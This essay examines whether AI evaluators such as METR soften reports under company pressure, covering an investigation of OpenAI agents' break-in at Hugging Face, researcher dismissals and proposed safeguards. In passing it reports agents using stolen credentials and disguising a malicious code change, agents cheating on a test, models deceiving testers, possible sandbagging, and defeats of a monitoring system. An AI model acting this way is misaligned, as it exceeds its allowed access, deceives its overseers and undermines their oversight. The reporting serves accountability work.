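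Companies redacted some details, and METR wasn't free to publish them. METR could have objected more than it did. It says the missing details didn't matter to its conclusions, but they might have mattered to a reader who wanted to check those conclusions or draw different ones.

The unflattering claims are harder to classify. A careful evaluator would drop a claim that was irrelevant or that it could not defend, even if it owed the company nothing. But if METR held criticism to a higher standard than praise, the report would favour the companies even if every sentence in it were true. METR made this admission in a paragraph about its relationships with companies, which suggests that it thought those relationships had played some part.

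The lack of comparisons fits the definition best. METR examined four companies over the same month, and a regulator would want to know which of them had the weakest safeguards. METR may have had a good reason not to say, since the companies may have shared different amounts of information and a ranking could have put the most open one at a disadvantage. But METR presented this choice, too, as a result of its need for good relationships. The omission doesn't affect the conclusion about the industry, but it prevents readers from drawing one about any particular company.

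### The Hugging Face investigation

The problem was sharper in the August report because it concerned a single company and an embarrassing incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR investigated it on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions of the investigation in detail.

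| Part of the work | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026, which left out related events before and after | OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, mostly about what the agents did and why | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| Time on the premises | Two days at first, then six over three visits | OpenAI, after the investigators pointed out gaps |
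| Word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning | Over 100 in the private report to OpenAI, at most 30 in the public one | OpenAI, to protect its intellectual property |
| Structure, emphasis, clarity and tone | Edits after OpenAI's feedback | The investigators |

The investigators could not report what they had no chance to examine, so the limits on scope were not self-censorship, but they were significant. The day before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a post on what such an investigation could cover. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled questions in that post. Three of the post's other topics were out of scope: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed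 to their misbehaviour. This was a reasonable question, although the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's model to the test.

The investigators got more access by saying what was missing. They first worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected. After they noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The extra time on that last visit also let them correct a mistake that nobody had any reason to hide. They had taken a recurring term in the agents' messages for a phase of a project, but it was an agent's name.

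Fear aside, the report may also be too lenient because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse 1,300 very long transcripts, which nobody could have read in six days. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not clearly identify this as malicious or deceptive. METR warned that its picture of the agents might be too charitable.

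Self-censorship is most likely in the wording of the report. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a note, METR said they were "consciously aware" that they might discourage AI developers from inviting outside researchers after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

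This comes closer to self-censorship than most of what METR admitted in May. The investigators named a consequence they feared and the decisions it influenced, and nothing in their published terms obliged them to change the tone. They didn't publish a list of the edits. Some may only have made a sentence clearer, while others may have moved an awkward finding to a less prominent place. GAO would have had to disclose and explain any significant change to a finding, whereas METR disclosed only the kinds of edits it made.

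The published text is still fairly blunt. It calls the incident an attack, describes the agents' projects as cheating, and lists what OpenAI put out of scope.

### Is it ever right to soften a report?

The investigators worried that a report could discourage any developer from letting in any outsider, not just METR. On this view, softening a report now could be worthwhile if it made more reports possible later. The public learns far more from six reports that each contain 90% of what matters than from one complete report with no others after it.

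The argument is respectable, but it would justify softening every report, because there will always be another incident to investigate. Companies could also learn that they can get a softer report by seeming reluctant to invite outsiders back. And readers can't allow for the missing 10% if they don't know what it contains.

It is also unclear whether the fear was justified. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR for an embedded assessment less than three months after the August report, and Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access in October. Companies may tolerate criticism better than METR expected, or the softening may have worked, and the public record fits either explanation.

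One reader put the problem more harshly in a comment on the May report: "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That point about bargaining power is hard to dispute. The reader also wrote that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships, but the reasons METR gave were that the claims were weak and of little relevance.

Some readers of the August report argued that an investigation should not be called independent when the company can redact the text and refuse to invite the investigators back. Others thought METR should have pulled out once it knew how much was out of scope. METR responded partly by disclosing the exclusions in the report. It also argued that the investigation set a strong precedent and that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable. If METR had refused, the public would have had to rely more on OpenAI's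 own account of the incident. The investigators did not see that account before publication or check its claims, so METR's involvement is not an endorsement of it.

### Unfavourable findings that evaluators did publish

Evaluators have published many findings that must have been unwelcome to AI companies. METR's May conclusion was bad news for four of the largest developers. METR added in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written for its supporters, that the access it had received let it state a limit on the risk without caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR also announced in 2026 that an employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

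METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has been blunter than METR is in its reports. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) reproduces a statement in which she called things "chaotic and rushed" and wrote that AI companies had trained models on material they meant to avoid. She also thought that developers were likely on track to build AI systems capable of causing human extinction, possibly within a few years. METR would probably not let her write this if it were terrified of offending AI companies.

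Apollo Research has also reported tests in which leading models deceived the people using or testing them. The UK AI Security Institute published an incident report, which METR cited in August, on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

These publications show that evaluators release some unwelcome findings. Outsiders still can't tell how much, if anything, evaluators left out, because they don't know how much the evaluators found.

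Barnes described a similar difficulty with AI models in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do a mediocre job. She didn't think this very likely, but the test would give the same result whether the model was weak or hiding its abilities. Readers of an evaluator's report may likewise be unable to tell whether the evaluator had nothing more to report or held findings back.

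Criticising a whole industry is safer for an evaluator than criticising one company, because no single company has much reason to retaliate. Barnes's statement named no company, and METR avoided comparisons in May. The August report did criticise one company, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. At Anthropic, an employee initiated the exercise that found the vulnerabilities. Publishing a finding that a named company still wanted to keep secret would be a better test of an evaluator's nerve. Outsiders can seldom recognise such a finding even once it is published, because reports rarely record what the company objected to.

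METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of an Anthropic risk report. METR told readers that it had seen five passages Anthropic withheld from the public version, and it tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

METR's openness also makes it look worse than evaluators that disclose less. Another evaluator may have contested fewer redactions and dropped stronger claims without saying so. If readers trust METR less because of its admissions, other evaluators will have a reason not to make similar ones.

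### The dismissals at OpenAI

The August investigation depended on OpenAI's employees as well as its data. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. About five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, the investigators' main technical contact, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

CNBC's account, in which Korbak and Balesni blamed their firing on their contact with evaluators, simplifies what the two men wrote. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given him this reason only verbally and without details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

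Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he took this as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, and that he called the dismissals pretextual.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it repeated that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It also alleged a breach of trust beyond what they had described in their open letter, without specifying it. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

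The two sides may partly be describing the same events. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, a Russian-language report relaying the Associated Press, the letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. An employee could honestly remove everything he considered sensitive and still leave in something the company considered secret. This would not explain the further breach of trust that OpenAI alleged, which outsiders can't assess because OpenAI hasn't described it.

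Korbak's earlier posts are also inconclusive. As thezvi recorded, he had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI could reasonably cite this as evidence that it tolerated criticism, but Korbak could reply that it later stopped doing so.

The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever side is right. Wang described the message to her former colleagues as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and can protect the people involved. But it also means employees can't tell what the three did wrong. If OpenAI had explained, for example, that someone sent METR a particular kind of document, others could avoid doing that and keep talking.

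In DeAngelo's terms, an employee who is too frightened to tell an evaluator about a problem lowers the chance of discovery, while an evaluator that censors itself lowers the chance of reporting. An evaluator that withholds a finding still has it, perhaps in its notes or a private draft, and can publish it later or answer questions about it. It has nothing to publish later if the employee never mentioned the problem.

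One can also lead to the other. Suppose an employee tells METR about a problem that only three people in the company know about. METR might leave it out of a report because publishing it would expose the employee. This would count as self-censorship under the definition, even though METR would be afraid for the employee and not for itself. Few people would blame METR for it, but the public still wouldn't learn about the problem.

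Korbak and Balesni both worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The two organisations still reached their agreement in November, so OpenAI didn't end the relationship. It is much harder to find out whether OpenAI's employees now speak to METR as freely as they did in August.

### What nobody has counted

None of the surveys and interviews consulted measures how often AI evaluators censor themselves. METR's admissions are the most direct evidence, but METR doesn't say how many claims it dropped or how many redactions it let pass. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) asked companies six survey questions about external safety testing before deployment. Companies can describe the terms they offered evaluators but can't know what an evaluator decided not to write.

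Interviews with evaluators are not much better for this purpose. *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) covered METR's relationship with AI companies, but an evaluator afraid to criticise a company in a report would probably also be afraid to admit that fear in a public interview. An open letter that evaluators issued in September 2026, signed by more than 200 researchers, provides some collective testimony. According to Reuters, the signatories asked for protection from retaliation and independent control of findings. They presumably think that retaliation is possible, though this doesn't show that any of them has stayed silent because of it.

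Evaluators' files probably contain better evidence. METR wrote private reports to the companies in both of its 2026 investigations, and someone with access could compare them with the published versions. The comparison would show which findings were removed or softened after a company saw them, but would miss anything the writers left out of the first draft because they expected the company to object. An anonymous survey could cover those omissions, but the field is so small that an evaluator who described a particular incident might be easy to identify.

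## Which protections could AI evaluators be given?

Protections can reduce evaluators' reasons for withholding findings even if nobody knows how many they withhold. Evaluators, researchers and legislators have proposed several, and each deals with a different kind of dependence.

| Protection | Dependence it reduces | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms that evaluators agree to insist on | Permission to publish; side business with the company | The company can hire someone who doesn't insist |
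| A levy that companies pay into a shared fund | Money | Access, and the choice of evaluator if the company still makes it |
| Assignment by a third party | Appointment; hope of future work | Access; the evaluator now depends on whoever assigns the work |
| A legal duty to undergo audits | The company's power to avoid evaluation altogether | Which auditor it picks, unless the law settles that too |
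| A right to information, with a referee for disputes | Access | Sympathy for the company's staff |
| Immunity from lawsuits | Fear of being sued over a report | Fear of losing the next engagement |

No single protection is enough. For example, an evaluator with a guaranteed income and complete freedom to publish still has no findings to report if the company gives it no access.

### Common terms

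AEF-1, the standard with the guideline on how many days an evaluation needs, is the oldest attempt to agree on terms. The AI Evaluator Forum issued it in 2025 as a list of minimum operating conditions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) recommends as a model its rule that people should take no part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own equity in it. The rule is easy to check, but it covers only the company under evaluation, so someone with shares in OpenAI could evaluate Anthropic and gain from a harsh report.

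The forum asked for much more in September 2026, within days of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to embed evaluators. The open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that depends on their findings.
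2. Each company embeds several evaluators and lets them explain where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of its own staff.
3. Evaluators may describe their access and terms, speak directly to the company's board, and publish both findings and evidence. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
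4. The company may not retaliate over unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue after a critical report.
5. Evaluators see what senior employees would see if they were doing the same risk assessment, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk to staff one-on-one.

The time limit on redactions matters because a company could otherwise hold up a report by never finishing its review. The fourth condition is weaker. The signatories name lawsuits and lost funding, but a company is most likely to retaliate by not inviting the evaluator back, which is hard to prove. The condition also doesn't cover a company's own employees, who may have more to fear than the evaluators do since OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

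METR set out its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October. The change in its review terms can be seen in two reviews of the same Anthropic risk report, published 16 days apart. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. They reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that their conclusions hadn't changed. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

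In the second review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The new terms may not be the reason for this public disagreement. The second team had seen extensive non-public data, which would have given it more to dispute than Jurkovic and colleagues, who had only the internal version of the risk report.

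The letter is stricter than METR's October terms about redactions, but METR is stricter about payment. METR accepted redactions of "any non-public information", which covers far more than the five interests the letter lists and more than the narrow categories Anthropic has announced for its highest tier. The letter lets an evaluator charge a company a fee that doesn't depend on the result, whereas METR takes no payment from AI companies. METR's right to disclose redactions doesn't protect it from being dropped as an evaluator.

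Other proposals address questions the letter leaves open. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have developers make safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify in public. A specific claim is harder to evade than a general assurance, but a developer that picks its own claims can pick ones that are easy to support. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria.

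*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how to handle a company's refusals. A company would need a specific reason to refuse a request for information and would have to give the evaluator that reason, much as US intelligence agencies must do with GAO. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to the government if that failed. The company would also publish which recommendations it meant to adopt, giving evaluators something like the follow-up that INTOSAI expects for national audit offices.

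All of these terms are voluntary, and companies have already avoided them. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the same day the forum published its letter, even though Accenture has the kind of side business that the first condition rules out. Apollo accepted less from OpenAI than it had called for. Common terms won't work while companies can still find credible evaluators who will accept less.

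### Who would pay, and who would choose

Many evaluators are small, and Tech Policy Press warned that this could make them financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. If a levy on AI companies' revenue funded evaluations, a company's payment would not depend on who evaluated it or what the report concluded. Suppose the companies that build the most advanced models have a combined revenue of $100 billion a year. A levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, and a company with $40 billion of that revenue would pay $40 million.

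That is a substantial sum in a field where METR's donors committed about $71 million in six months of 2026. A levy would also be steadier than donations because it would last as long as the law imposing it.

Evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, because the fund would shrink if revenue fell. But any one evaluator would have little incentive to soften its findings. If a damning report cost a company $10 billion in sales, the fund would lose $10 million, and all the evaluators it paid would share the loss.

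Kalkar and colleagues have worked out the most detailed plan for such a fund. Some of them work for organisations that it might one day pay, so they aren't disinterested, but they are specific about who would do what:

1. An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify, and for what kinds of work.
2. Evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they will need.
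3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks each bid for skill, security, staffing and conflicts of interest. It compares prices only among the bids that pass. If several evaluators qualify, they take turns or compete under published rules.
4. The company may object that an evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a different one.
5. The fund pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones. It pays no more for a favourable result, and no more for finding extra failures.

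The people who make the payments would not see the findings. The plan also guards against cut-price audits like those in Gujarat, because a low bid can't win unless the evaluator has first shown it can do the work.

Accounting and drug regulation offer only partial precedents for a fund that would pay AI evaluators directly. The law requires companies to pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, however, so a fund for AI evaluators would go further than accounting has. Drug companies' fees, which help pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, are a closer match, although a government agency does those reviews itself.

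A company can voluntarily fund its overseer in advance, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. It can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to add more, and Kalkar and colleagues note that the board relies wholly on Meta to keep the trust funded. An evaluator funded this way would be very independent at first but less so as the money ran down.

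Deciding who should control the fund is much harder. If the companies ran it together, they would regain as a group the power that each had given up. Kalkar and colleagues propose excluding both companies and evaluators from its governance. Under their proposal, a publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the PCAOB, and independent auditors would check its accounts every year.

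That puts a government body above the fund, and the President can now dismiss most commissioners at will. A President who disliked a run of critical reports could replace the commissioners, and the new ones could approve a smaller budget without anyone acting against a particular evaluator. Every evaluator would also have to please the administrator, because it assigns all the work. Published rules and rotation would limit this, and the administrator would at least have no models to sell. But an evaluator with a reputation for causing trouble might still keep narrowly losing bids.

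### What the laws provide

Legislators have acted faster to require or license audits than to change who controls the audits. The table lists the main measures as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo evaluation | Who chooses or approves the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer, from auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" |
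| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | A state agency designates qualified evaluators, for developers who want one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, for developers who sign it | Signatories, in specified situations | The developer, from "adequately qualified" independent evaluators |
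| FRONTIER AI Act (US) | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Evaluators need a licence through the Commerce Department |

Illinois has gone furthest. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that a large developer "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The developer therefore hires and presumably pays the auditor, so it isn't obvious how the auditor can be financially independent of frontier companies. Illinois probably takes financial independence to mean that the auditor can't own shares or have large side contracts, since a stricter reading would rule out anyone who charged a fee.

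The duty as quoted also does not specify what the auditor may see or who reads the report, and those details could determine whether the audit is useful. The law requires developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance may find that a company has followed its own framework even though that framework is weak.

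Under California's SB 813, an evaluator can win state recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire it. Recognition may help buyers and insurers tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones, but it does not address evaluators' payment or access. Connecticut will approve up to five evaluators in a pilot programme, and a company that passes an evaluation can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to seek evaluation, but also a reason to choose the most lenient of the approved evaluators.

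The EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluation, but developers that sign its Code of Practice must ensure that independent external evaluators test their models in situations that the Code lists. The Code calls for appropriate access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The EU was also still working out who counts as independent in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a July workshop on the independence and qualifications that evaluators should have.

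The federal FRONTIER AI Act has support from both parties, and its assessments would take place every six months, twice as often as those in Illinois. By October it had only been introduced, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Of these measures, it comes closest to the letter's condition on retaliation. The draft would also override some state laws on AI, so evaluators could gain immunity but lose some of what the states had given them.

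A law could even reduce what the public gets to read. Kalkar and colleagues would send full reports to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court when the company has to correct something. Everyone else would get a formal statement of the scope, overall result and limitations, plus anonymous findings pooled across many evaluations. It would be valuable for evaluators to report to officials who can act on secret findings, which mostly doesn't happen today. But METR already publishes detailed reviews of Anthropic by name, and gaining those official readers would not justify losing such reviews.

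The White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic and others signed, is a voluntary pledge to use outside evaluators, so it is weaker than any of the enacted duties. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four evaluators as fulfilling the accord. thezvi found this plausible, even though the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's earlier promise. A company can therefore apparently fulfill the accord on terms it negotiated itself. Illinois law, by contrast, will require large developers to have an auditor from 2028.

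### Objections to stronger protection

Legal powers expose an evaluator to political control. An evaluator that gets its licence, budget or authority from a government can lose it when the government changes, and recent US watchdogs have suffered worse losses. Government bodies also tend to hire slowly and pay less than the AI companies competing for the same people.

Brundage and colleagues would therefore leave the auditing to private organisations, commercial and nonprofit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would hold them to standards and could withdraw their accreditation, while the government would have final approval of the standards. Kalkar and colleagues likewise suggest that the body overseeing evaluators could be outside government, where salary caps and political shifts would not affect it. They cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees.

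This addresses the worry about hiring better than the worry about politics, because officials who approve standards can insist on weak ones. But the distance between officials and evaluators is still worth having, because officials would find it harder to bury one embarrassing report by rewriting a general standard than by telephoning the report's author.

A second worry is that audits will turn into paperwork, as they did in Gujarat. AI also changes too quickly for a yearly inspection. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure that leading developers release a model about every two months on average, so a company could release around six models between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding. Charnock and colleagues would keep evaluators inside the company continuously, with extra investigations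 after serious incidents.

Keeping evaluators continuously present at an AI company would make an audit harder to reduce to a checklist, but it could also make them as deferential to the company as some bank examiners became to their banks. Rotating individual evaluators while keeping a team in place would help, if there were enough evaluators.

There may not be enough qualified evaluators if conflict-of-interest rules are strict. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and heavily overlapping with the companies' own staff and contractors, and strict rules would shrink it further. How much depends on whom the rules exclude. Suppose 60 people can assess how a company monitors its AI agents, and each of four companies has recent ties to a different 12 of them. A rule that excludes only people with ties to the company being evaluated leaves 48 for each evaluation, while one that excludes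 anyone with ties to any of the four leaves the same 12 for all of them.

The narrower rule seems right for now, even though it lets people with a stake in one company judge its rivals. Evaluators could at least disclose such ties. Brundage and colleagues would also let organisations that lack some expertise form consortia or subcontract, and Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the shared fund on training and new entrants. They admit that nobody has yet set up institutions to certify AI evaluators, so new people will arrive slowly. Cooling-off periods, which Charnock and colleagues list as a way to protect companies' secrets, would leave even fewer evaluators available in the meantime.

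The last objection is the hardest to answer. A company that invites an evaluator wants something from the visit, if only good publicity, and its staff may talk freely, but a company forced to accept one may want only to pass. It can route every answer through its lawyers and stop writing down anything awkward. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may fear embedded evaluators will uncover improprieties that create legal risk. They suggest agreeing beforehand on how to publish findings, redact sensitive material and respond if a court or agency demands the evaluators' information. Such rules could reassure a company worried about leaks or surprises, but they give a company with something to hide little reason to be open.

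Kalkar and colleagues propose a better way to deal with that company. An arbitrator would make binding decisions on disputed requests for information, and evaluators could report "insufficient evidence" as a proper result. Today a company that withholds a file risks only a line about limited access near the end of a report. If a customer, an insurer or a regulator wouldn't accept a model without a clear result, the company would have to show the evaluator enough to reach one.
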